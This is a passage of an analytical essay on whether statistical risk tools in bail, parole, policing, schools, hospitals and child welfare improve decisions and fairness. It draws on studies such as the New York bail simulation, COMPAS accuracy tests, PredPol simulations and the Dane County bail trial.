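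Based on a simulation with New York data, the author estimates that predictive tools could cut pretrial detention by up to 41.9%. In a study of New York parole, where boards were releasing 20% of eligible prisoners, an algorithm could have released 80% without increasing crime. That figure falls to about 50% if the prisoners the boards refused were twice as dangerous as estimated. The author suggests that a similar tool might spare 80% of convicted people from prison at sentencing, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence and recommends an experiment.

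The estimated cut in street stops is 88%, which assumes that the pedestrians New York police did not stop included about as many identifiable weapon carriers as those they stopped. Even the "bare minimum" cut of 42% needs an assumption. The underlying study found that 58% of the stops would have recovered 90% of the weapons, and the author assumes that a tool could find the remaining 10% by choosing among all pedestrians.

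Under this rule, someone who commits a terrible crime but is unlikely to repeat it would go free at once. Slobogin, who also wants to use risk scores to reduce imprisonment, avoids this result by setting a minimum punishment for each offence. The rule could also encourage crime among people who expect a low score. The author replies that few people could work out their score in advance, that builders could retrain the tool on data about anyone who exploited it, and that a greater chance of being caught deters crime more than a longer sentence does. The first reply relies on the kind of secrecy that advocates of disclosure want to end.

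### Bias-impact and what it counts

A policy that frees most prisoners can still raise the share of prisoners who are Black. *Abolition by Algorithm* illustrates this with an imaginary country whose population is 12% Black.

| | Now | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Black share of prisoners | 33% | 40% |
| Black prisoners (A) | 330,000 | 40,000 |
| Black prisoners at 12% (F) | 120,000 | 12,000 |
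| Excess (A − F) | 210,000 | 28,000 |

By the usual measures the policy makes the country less fair, because the Black share rises from 33% to 40%. But the number of Black prisoners above the fair level falls by 182,000. The author proposes a measure of this change called *bias-impact*:

B = ((A₁ − F₁) − (A₂ − F₂)) / (A₁ − F₁)

A is the number of people in the disadvantaged group who suffer the harmful outcome, and F is the number who would suffer it if the policy were fair. Subscript 1 refers to the present and subscript 2 to the new policy. Here B is 182,000/210,000, or 87%.

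The calculation assumes that a fair prison population would have the same racial make-up as the country. Every Black prisoner beyond 12% of the prison population then counts as a victim of discrimination, even if part of the gap comes from different rates of offending. The author says users can define F by another standard, such as equal false positive rates, which would give different numbers. No version of the formula can identify which prisoners are in the excess.

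The measure also gives large cuts a high score regardless of how a state makes them. If the imaginary country freed nine out of ten prisoners by lottery, the Black share would stay at 33%, the excess would fall to 21,000, and B would be 90%. Because the formula compares totals, it leaves out anyone imprisoned under the new policy who would have been free under the old one.

A Black resident would be worse off relative to everyone else, with 4.9 times the average chance of imprisonment among other residents instead of 3.6 times. The author gives this less weight, on the view that discrimination is wrong mainly for what it does to individuals, though a skewed prison population can also suggest that society values some people less than others. It would be hard to justify keeping 290,000 Black people in prison to stop the Black share from rising. But a state may not have to choose, because it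 could also adjust its releases to keep that share down.

### The Super Difference Principle

*Abolition by Algorithm* offers a stricter test for readers who still care about the distribution. The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle allows an inequality only if the worst-off people do better than they would under any alternative. The paper's *Super Difference Principle* also requires that the group that was worst off before gain the most.

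Suppose the imaginary country has 300 million people, 60% of them white, and that the number of white prisoners falls from 300,000 to 30,000. The imprisonment rate falls from 0.92% to 0.11% for Black people (0.81 percentage points) and from 0.17% to 0.02% for white people (0.15 points). The drop is more than five times as large for Black people, so the policy passes. Measured proportionally, however, imprisonment falls by 90% for white people and 88% for Black people, so the policy would fail.

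The result also depends on which alternatives count as practicable. The author considers mental-health teams, local mediators who try to stop violence, and restorative justice, and finds little evidence that any of them could replace much policing or prison yet. For example, a team in Eugene, Oregon, handled 17% of emergency calls, but fewer than 2% of its calls involved an identifiable report of a crime. Finally, the test treats each racial group as a unit, but the 120 people in the earlier example who lose their freedom are worse off even if their group gains.

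The author also claims that such policies ease the conflict between definitions of fairness. The impossibility theorems show that a tool can't satisfy every definition perfectly, but it can do better than judges on several at once. Suppose judges overestimate everyone's risk and overestimate Black defendants' risk by more. An accurate tool would remove the extra error, which would narrow the gaps in both wrongful detention and total detention. In the parole study, a tool could have removed the racial gap in imprisonment with almost no drop in releases or rise in crime. But the author acknowledges that judges don't write down the probabilities behind their decisions, so nobody can check whether the tool improves on them by every definition.

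Another worry, Harcourt's ratchet, is that early disparities in policing grow over time. *Abolition by Algorithm* compares arrests to infections. If each arrest leads to an average of 1.2 more, for example because people lose their jobs, 100 arrests lead to 120 and then 144. If each leads to 0.8 more, 100 arrests lead to 80 and then 64. Less policing might bring that average below one for every group. The model is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate the average for any group.

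### Why existing programmes did not bring large cuts

More than 60% of Americans live in places that use a risk tool before trial, yet none of these places has seen reductions on this scale. *Abolition by Algorithm* attributes this mainly to the design of the programmes. Even Virginia, which adopted risk scores to reduce imprisonment, aimed for a cut of only 25%. It achieved no net reduction, because judges were free to ignore the scores. Police forces that used predictions were usually trying to reduce crime rather than policing.

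The author also blames old software. This explanation is less convincing for Virginia, where researchers found that a newer machine-learning method predicted reoffending no better than a traditional one.

The proposal would make the scores harder for judges to ignore. A judge who departs from a score might have to give written reasons, or state their own estimate of the risk so that others could check it later. Eventually, the score might be binding. Judges could then no longer correct for a mistake in someone's file, and a binding score may be unlawful in Wisconsin, where the Loomis ruling requires judges to be free to disregard a score.

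Reform can also stall because staff lack the time to carry it out. Chohlas-Wood (2026) makes this argument in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* about New York City, which looks certain to miss its 2027 legal deadline to close the Rikers Island jails. Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics for the city's police, says reforms place "information burdens" on overworked staff, who have to examine cases more closely and consider alternatives. Hiring enough people would cost too much, and Chohlas-Wood sees a role for technology in policing, prosecution and jails. This is a reason to give staff tools that save time, but such tools need not predict anyone's behaviour. They could, for example, speed up a release by finding missing paperwork in a case file.

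### Whether a tool for release would stay one

Abolitionists can reply that a tool that ranks people for release also ranks them for detention. In the parole study, the same algorithm could have been used either to release 80% of eligible prisoners or to cut the rearrest rate among parolees from 33% to 10% while keeping just as many people in prison. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between these uses, and that will usually be a legislature, court or agency rather than the people being scored.

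*Abolition by Algorithm* answers that the two sides can bargain. They might agree, for instance, to imprison half as many people and reduce crime among those released by 30%, which would give each side something it could not win alone. The paper predicts that large cities, where many voters are Democrats, will favour release. But a later legislature could change the threshold after a single notorious crime, and it would already have everyone's scores.

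One of the author's legal suggestions increases this risk. The Supreme Court has restricted mandatory sentence increases based on facts that no jury has found. To avoid this restriction, the author proposes that legislatures set a high default sentence for each crime and require reductions for people with low scores. If a later legislature repealed the reductions, the high sentences would remain.

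Abolitionists also fear that reforms based on risk scores would make the remaining detention look justified. *Racializing Algorithms* describes scholars who doubt that the scores will reduce imprisonment, and who think they legitimise and extend the use of criminal enforcement to control poor people. The article itself rejects the idea that the law must choose between adjusting the tools and abolishing them. *Abolition by Algorithm* calls the proposal a "non-reformist reform", the legal scholar Amna Akbar's term for a step that shifts power away from police and prisons. The proposal would leave fewer people under the state's control, and its author expects Black Americans to benefit most.

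That answers the worry about numbers better than the worry about legitimacy. In the earlier example, the tool leaves 200 people in detention, and police would not have rearrested 80 of them if they had been released. Each of the 80 would have to argue for release before a court that had just released everyone else and believed it was holding only dangerous people.

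## How well the tools predict, and what they predict

A court that releases people by risk score can justify detaining the rest only if the scores identify those who would otherwise do serious harm. Advocates of repair cite research in which formulas beat professional judgement. The plan in *Abolition by Algorithm* depends on ranking prisoners accurately enough to release most of them safely. But Wang and colleagues include the limits of prediction among the seven flaws they identify. The two sides disagree about how often the predictions come true and whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters.

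### Measuring a ranking

Most studies of predictive tools report an *AUC* (short for "area under the curve"). Pick at random one person who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave the first person the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(r(X₁) > r(X₀)) + ½ P(r(X₁) = r(X₀))

Here X₁ is the person who had the outcome, X₀ is the person who did not, and r is the score. Suppose police rearrest two people, who had scores of 8 and 5, and do not rearrest three others, who had scores of 6, 3 and 2. Pairing each rearrested person with each of the others makes six pairs. The tool ranks every pair correctly except the 5 and the 6, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

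An AUC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the outcome is, which makes it easier to compare tools. But it doesn't show how many of the people a tool flags will be flagged wrongly. *Accuracy*, the share of yes-or-no predictions that prove correct, does depend on how common the outcome is. In ProPublica's table, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65%. Predicting that no one would be rearrested would have been correct for 55%.

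### COMPAS against untrained people

Dressel and Farid (2018) ran the best-known test of COMPAS's accuracy in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that offers small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. After each prediction, the participant learned whether it was right.

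On average, the participants were right 62% of the time. Pooling their answers about each defendant raised this to 67%, which was not significantly different from COMPAS's 65.2%. Both the participants and the software made significantly different errors about Black and white defendants, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions predicted recidivism nearly as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid contrast these two inputs with the software's 137. That comparison is a little unfair, because Northpointe's guide lists only 25 items for the general recidivism scale. Still, a clerk could calculate a two-input score on paper, and the defendant could check it. This weakens the case for using a secret formula more than the case for using any formula.

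In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy for people, because judges read long, untidy files and rarely find out straight away whether they were right. The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of cases, two scored by COMPAS and two by another widely used questionnaire, the LSI-R. They gave feedback to only some participants, chosen at random. In the LSI-R cases, some participants also received details such as the person's employment and drug use.

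The result held under the original conditions, where people were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. But when participants predicted rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the defendants, they were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, while COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was.

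Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have matched the 89%, so the rankings provide better evidence. In one set of LSI-R cases, 9% of people went back to prison. Participants who had the extra details but no feedback ranked everyone by risk, and the riskier half of their ranking contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% for a random half. The share was 74% with the LSI-R's ranking and 80% with a formula that Lin and colleagues created.

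Scientific American reported that researchers involved in the 2018 study contested these findings. Neither study found people or software close to perfect. The later experiment's conditions were closer to those a judge works under, so a formula probably ranks defendants better than an unaided judge, although the participants were not judges. Neither experiment shows that a formula needs to be complicated. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of machine-learned models of reoffending, gives a typical AUC of 0.74, about halfway between a coin toss and a perfect ranking. Simple statistical models did about as well as complex ones.

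### Predicting how lives turn out

A much larger test of prediction, the Fragile Families Challenge, took place in 2017. The organisers gave researchers survey data on more than 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, hardship at home and whether a parent had been laid off. The organisers measured success with R²:

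R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average for everyone scores 0. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.19 means that the squared errors fell by 19%, so the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average grade for every child. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best models from the 160 teams only slightly outperformed a simple benchmark, which used four variables chosen by an expert.

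In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, since the six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). But for the median outcome, the full procedure improved R² by only 0.01 over a formula with a single input.

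These results don't transfer directly to courts and welfare offices. The models predicted outcomes six years ahead, while many agencies predict over weeks or months and often have records on far more people. Cantrell and colleagues also tested only standard methods. But their test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models were not used to predict outcomes for a later generation of children.

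Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a contest with much more data, described in *Births are difficult to predict*. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used government registers that cover the whole population, and others used a small but detailed survey. The table shows the best model for each data source.

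| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share of new parents the model found | 64% | 66% |
| Share of predicted new parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| F1 score | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The *F1 score* combines the two percentages above it. If R is the share of new parents found and P is the share of flags that were correct, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Births were more common in the survey group, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But the register model also did worse when both models made predictions about the same people. A formula based only on people's survey answers about whether they intended to have children scored 0.64.

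Two teams tried newer methods on the registers. One adapted a large language model, and the other trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind such models, on sequences of life events. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the best of the older methods. The contest took place in 2024, so it didn't test the language models of 2026. There is certainly room for improvement, because Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of luck in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure and estimated that chance alone would limit a register model to a score between 0.88 and 0.96.

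A newer language model has done better on a different task. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey, then cut other histories off at a random point and had the model predict the next event. It predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15% for the older method. The model therefore improved much more on the timing of events than on their type. Some of the events are also easy to predict. For example, people who start military service nearly always finish it next.

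New kinds of information may improve predictions as much as new models do. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. A court or welfare office that wanted similar gains might have to collect much more personal material.

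Even then, some of what determines a life happens after the data are collected. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to find out why such predictions fail. They fail partly because later events can change a family's course and small differences between people can grow over the years. Shorter forecasts leave less time for either, so a tool that predicts whether someone will miss a court date next month may do much better than one that predicts what a child's life will be like at 15.

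### Good rankings in schools and hospitals

Wisconsin gives schools a score for each pupil's risk of dropping out, so that staff can step in early. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data and found that it ranked pupils accurately but had done little or nothing to raise graduation rates. The same year, journalists at The Markup found that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. Both findings can be true because most pupils graduate, so even a good ranking can put many future graduates in the high-risk group.

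Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that because Wisconsin is so segregated, data about whole schools or districts would predict dropout as reliably as the individual scores. The state could then direct money and training to struggling schools without labelling any child. In the 2025 version of the study, Perdomo and colleagues say their argument for this kind of targeting would hold even if individual predictions were highly accurate and schools had effective ways to help. An agency should therefore ask how much an individual score adds to what it already knows about a person's surroundings.

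Hospitals use similar scores to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for the sepsis tool it released in 2017. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. Liu and colleagues note in their review of prediction and intervention that the tool had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts about 18% of all patients. Epic later stopped selling this one-size-fits-all version.

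Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies covering 922,754 patients and found a combined AUC of 0.65. Epic's figures may have been accurate for the three sites where it tested the tool, but they were a poor guide to how it would perform at other hospitals.

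The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 from 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. But the study also found a low share of correct alerts and a heavy burden on staff. When an illness is rare, most alerts may be false even if the tool ranks patients well. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a tool detects 16 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would raise 98 false alarms, and only 14% of its alerts would be correct. A hospital might accept six false alarms for each real case if a nurse can check a patient in a few minutes, but that ratio would be much harder to defend if each alarm sent someone to jail.

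### Arrests as a record of crime

All the accuracy figures for COMPAS measure how well it predicts what police will record. Police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people. The records also mix serious offences with minor ones. In the Dressel and Farid experiment, any new misdemeanour or felony counted as reoffending, so an arrest for shoplifting counted as much as one for a shooting.

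If the gaps in the records were spread evenly, a tool could still rank people correctly, but uneven policing can make a useless tool look good. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 use illegal drugs. Police catch 20 of the users in the first neighbourhood and five in the second. A tool that uses only people's neighbourhood to predict drug use has an AUC of 0.5, since the rates are the same, but its AUC for drug arrests is 0.65. A researcher who tested it against arrest records would conclude that it had some skill at finding drug users, although it only predicts where police make more arrests.

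Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this problem with real records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product that forecasts where crimes will happen from the places and times of earlier ones, on Oakland's police records of drug crime from 2010. They used it to select places for police to patrol on each day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey and population data.

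Estimated drug use was spread over much of Oakland, but recorded crimes were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas, and the algorithm chose those areas. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The extra records created a feedback loop in which the algorithm rated the same places as even riskier.

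This was a simulation, and police did not use the software this way in Oakland. PredPol's makers have also said they don't use it to predict drug crime. Drug offences are an extreme case because nobody usually reports them, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. Records of burglary and robbery are more informative because victims may call the police, though some never do.

In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup examined 23,631 predictions of such crimes that the same company, by then called Geolitica, had made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The police said they had rarely, if ever, used the predictions, so the rate was probably not low because patrols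 had prevented the other crimes.

Software with a low success rate can still be better than chance. Each PredPol forecast typically covers a square 500 feet across for one shift. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 such squares. If one robbery happened in the city during a shift, a square chosen at random would have about a 0.15% chance of containing it. The software may have been several times more accurate than that, but an officer who followed its predictions would still have gone to the wrong place more than 99 times in 100.

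Some tools predict convictions instead of arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model trained to predict a new conviction within three years, partly to avoid the bias in arrest data. Using convictions removes cases in which a court clears the defendant, but it can't add people whom police never arrested, so the effects of uneven patrols largely remain. A hospital can make a similar mistake by treating health costs as a measure of medical need.

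### How much risk would justify detention

Even a tool with a good target and a high AUC may not find anyone dangerous enough to detain. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to work out how dangerous a person must be to justify detention by asking people to choose between jail and being the victim of a crime. They reasoned that detention before trial must prevent more harm than it causes, and that the harm to the detained person counts in full because the law presumes them innocent. Respondents had to imagine both harms happening to themselves, so they couldn't dismiss jail as something that happens to other people.

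The typical respondent considered one day in jail about as bad as a burglary, three days about as bad as a robbery, and a month about as bad as a serious assault. If D is the harm of a period of detention and C is the harm of the crime it might prevent, detention is worthwhile only if the chance p that the person would commit the crime in that period satisfies

p > D/C

D and C are about equal for a month in jail and a serious assault, so to justify jailing the defendant, a court would have to be practically certain that he or she would otherwise assault someone during that month.

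In the Broward data, police rearrested 11% of defendants for a violent crime over two years, an average of about 0.5% a month. A group with ten times the average risk would have a monthly rate of about 5%. Stevenson and Mayson therefore conclude that no risk tool can identify people whose risk of violent crime warrants detention.

People who answer such a survey may never have been in jail or suffered a serious assault, so their answers could be badly off. If they exaggerated the harm of jail tenfold, the required risk would be 10% a month, still twice the rate in the high-risk group. But arrests also undercount violence. If police made an arrest for only half of violent crimes, the group's true rate would be about 10%, and detention would roughly break even. Either correction alone would leave the required risk above the group's rate. The calculation also leaves out neighbours' fear of crime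 and the losses to a detainee's children and employer.

The result applies to detention based on a general risk score, not on specific evidence such as a threat to a witness. The required risk is also lower for the most serious crimes, because C is larger, but murder is so rare that a tool is even less likely to predict it.

### What evidence would settle the point

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement about a particular tool by testing it where the agency intends to use it, on people the agency scored after the tool was built. They would compare the tool with the decisions of real officials who had the same files, and with a simple formula that uses two or three inputs. If the formula ranked people as well as the tool did, the agency would have no reason to buy a more complicated or secret one. If the officials also did as well, the agency could not justify using any score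 on grounds of accuracy.

The researchers would also need a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on whom the agency watches. For crime, they could use surveys of victims and anonymous surveys in which people report their own offences. These surveys can show whether arrests greatly overstate the difference in crime between some neighbourhoods, though they can't show whether a particular defendant reoffended. To estimate what would have happened if detained defendants had been released, researchers could compare the defendants of lenient and strict judges.

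Finally, they should report how many people the agency would detain or investigate needlessly for each serious harm it prevented, at the threshold it plans to use. A legislature could set a limit on that number beforehand. This test would not answer Schwerzmann's objection to sentencing by prediction, but everyone else could use it to judge whether the tool was good enough for its purpose.

Hiring is furthest from having this kind of evidence. Vendors publicise bias audits but not independent tests of accuracy. Some employers judge applicants partly by how long they wait before popping a balloon in a computer game, a task that Narayanan thinks has little to do with any job skill.

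## What officials do with the scores

A court can buy a tool that ranks defendants well and still make the same decisions as before, because judges are usually free to ignore the scores. Decisions can also get worse if judges defer to a score when it is wrong. A tool's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether people fare better when officials have it, and supporters and critics disagree about this too.

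The largest estimated effects come from simulations, in which researchers replay old cases as if officials had followed the tool. Most field studies of officials who were given the scores have found much smaller effects.

### The New York bail simulation

*Abolition by Algorithm* took its estimate of a 41.9% cut in pretrial detention from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, using each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. Their main outcome was failure to appear in court, which they call "crime" for short. It was the only risk that New York law let judges consider when setting bail.

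To get round the problem of selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse, who see similar defendants because they receive their cases more or less by chance. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict one each hear 100 cases.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge's 90, minus the ten with the highest scores | 80 | 12 |

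For the last row, the researchers start with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and use the tool to pick ten to hypothetically jail. Because all 90 were free, the researchers know that six of those ten missed court. The strict judge jails ten more people than the lenient judge and prevents three missed court dates, while jailing the tool's ten would have prevented six.

New York's stricter judges did not concentrate on high-risk defendants when they jailed more people, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges did. This suggests that judges often reacted to striking details of a case that had little to do with risk.

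The comparison with lenient judges only covers jailing more people than those judges did. To estimate the effect of changing the rule for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the tool could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. New York's judges had jailed about a quarter of defendants, so the second option would lower that share to roughly 15%. They also found that violent crime and racial disparities could fall at the same time.

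These results depend on the tool deciding every case and on judges wanting to prevent the outcome it predicts. A judge who jails a man because his partner is afraid of him may look mistaken in the data, even if the judge never expected him to miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues checked their results against several other aims that judges might have. But a later analysis of the same data, which *Man and machine* discusses, found that the effect of replacing all the judges' decisions depends on assumptions about policy preferences, such as how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date.

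### Kentucky's judges and the advice they stopped taking

Kentucky had calculated risk scores for defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the scores and recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk, but judges still made the final decision. In a 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the change.

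In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but by the start of 2016 more than half of this gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The total number of people released changed even less, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay bail would have managed to pay it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by 4.

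Narayanan noted that Black and white defendants gained about equally within each county, and that white defendants gained more overall because judges in mostly white rural counties changed their decisions most. Judges may also have read the same label differently for Black and white defendants. A 2019 study that Criminal Legal News describes found that they were more likely to override a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. The two findings are compatible, since the first compares everyone in a county and the second compares people with the same score, but they suggest different remedies. A state could address the gap between counties by training rural and urban judges to the same standard, but this would do little about a judge who interprets "moderate" differently depending on the defendant's race.

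The 2011 law also changed other parts of criminal justice, which weakens Stevenson's before-and-after comparison. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation by comparing cases on either side of the score at which it applied, before and after June 2011. Judges were already using the scores before then, so the recommendation was the new element. In cases near the cut-off, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common.

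Albright argues that the advice made release less risky for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. On this account, the wording that goes with a score can matter as much as the score, and a county that buys a tool is also choosing which decisions its judges can easily defend. The estimate covers only borderline cases, though, and doesn't show whether the extra leniency was wise.

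### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial gives better evidence, because chance determines in which cases the judge sees the score. Researchers ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). This tool uses age and nine facts about a person's criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for violence. A second formula combines the ratings with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant go home without paying. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered the cases in the order they arrived and calculated a PSA for every one, but showed it to the judge in only about half.

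In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data from the trial. The percentages below come from the case counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

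Seeing the score brought the judge's decisions slightly closer to the recommendations, but the judge demanded cash bail about as often as before and made errors at the same rate. The court would have done worse if it had always followed the formula, mainly because it would have demanded cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A large language model of the time also did worse than the judge. The formula did poorly partly because of its threshold, which led it to recommend cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it. A more lenient threshold might have done better with the same scores.

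Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They followed defendants for two years and found that the court was somewhat harsher towards people with high scores when it could see the scores. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all defendants whose scores were available were accused of a new crime, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

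Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA ranked Dane County's defendants poorly, since people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave on a signature bond but behave if they had to post bail.

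As a rough calculation, suppose a score changes 6% of bail decisions and 5% of the people affected respond to bail. The score would then alter the behaviour of 0.3% of defendants, and some of those changes would be for the worse. Even a perfect prediction is of little use when the decision hardly affects the outcome, as in Wang and colleagues' example of the student who was planning to move away.

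The main weakness of the interim analysis is that it covers a single judge. The trial also gave the same court scores in some cases but not in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate several judges with different biases, and measured how much the estimated effect on decisions would shift. For example, if a judge learns from the scores in one half of the cases and applies the lesson to the other half, the comparison will understate the tool's effect.

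### When judges override a score

The Dane County judge did better than the formula, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90% of judges in another American city were less accurate than an algorithm in the cases where they overrode it. Their study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, covered bail decisions from October 2016 onwards. Most of those judges would have done about as well by overriding the algorithm at random.

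The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues have some evidence that these judges made better use of facts the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to something dramatic in a case. Like the New York simulation, the study relies on estimates of what detained people would have done, and it covers one city. It also evaluates overrides by whether defendants misbehaved, though judges may have other aims.

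Virginia's sentencing tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often treated youth as a reason for mercy. If the judges had followed the scores, they would have sent more young people to prison. Someone who thinks that youth reduces blame would not count every departure from the scores as a mistake.

Binding scores, which *Abolition by Algorithm* supports as an eventual goal, would therefore correct many bad overrides but also prevent some good ones. A court could try to identify the judges who override well and let only them do so, but it would need years of data on each judge. Public pressure on judges is a poor substitute. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain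 high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed.

### Race and the Allegheny screening tool

Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. For each report, the software estimates how likely the county is to place a child in foster care within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. A screener then decides whether to send an investigator. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor objects.

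The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in 2018 that such a tool monitors poor families most closely because it draws on records of public services that richer families can avoid. Since Black families in the county are more likely to be poor and to have had earlier contact with the child welfare agency, the same records could raise their scores. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues tested this with four years of the county's data. If the tool had made every decision, the share of children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

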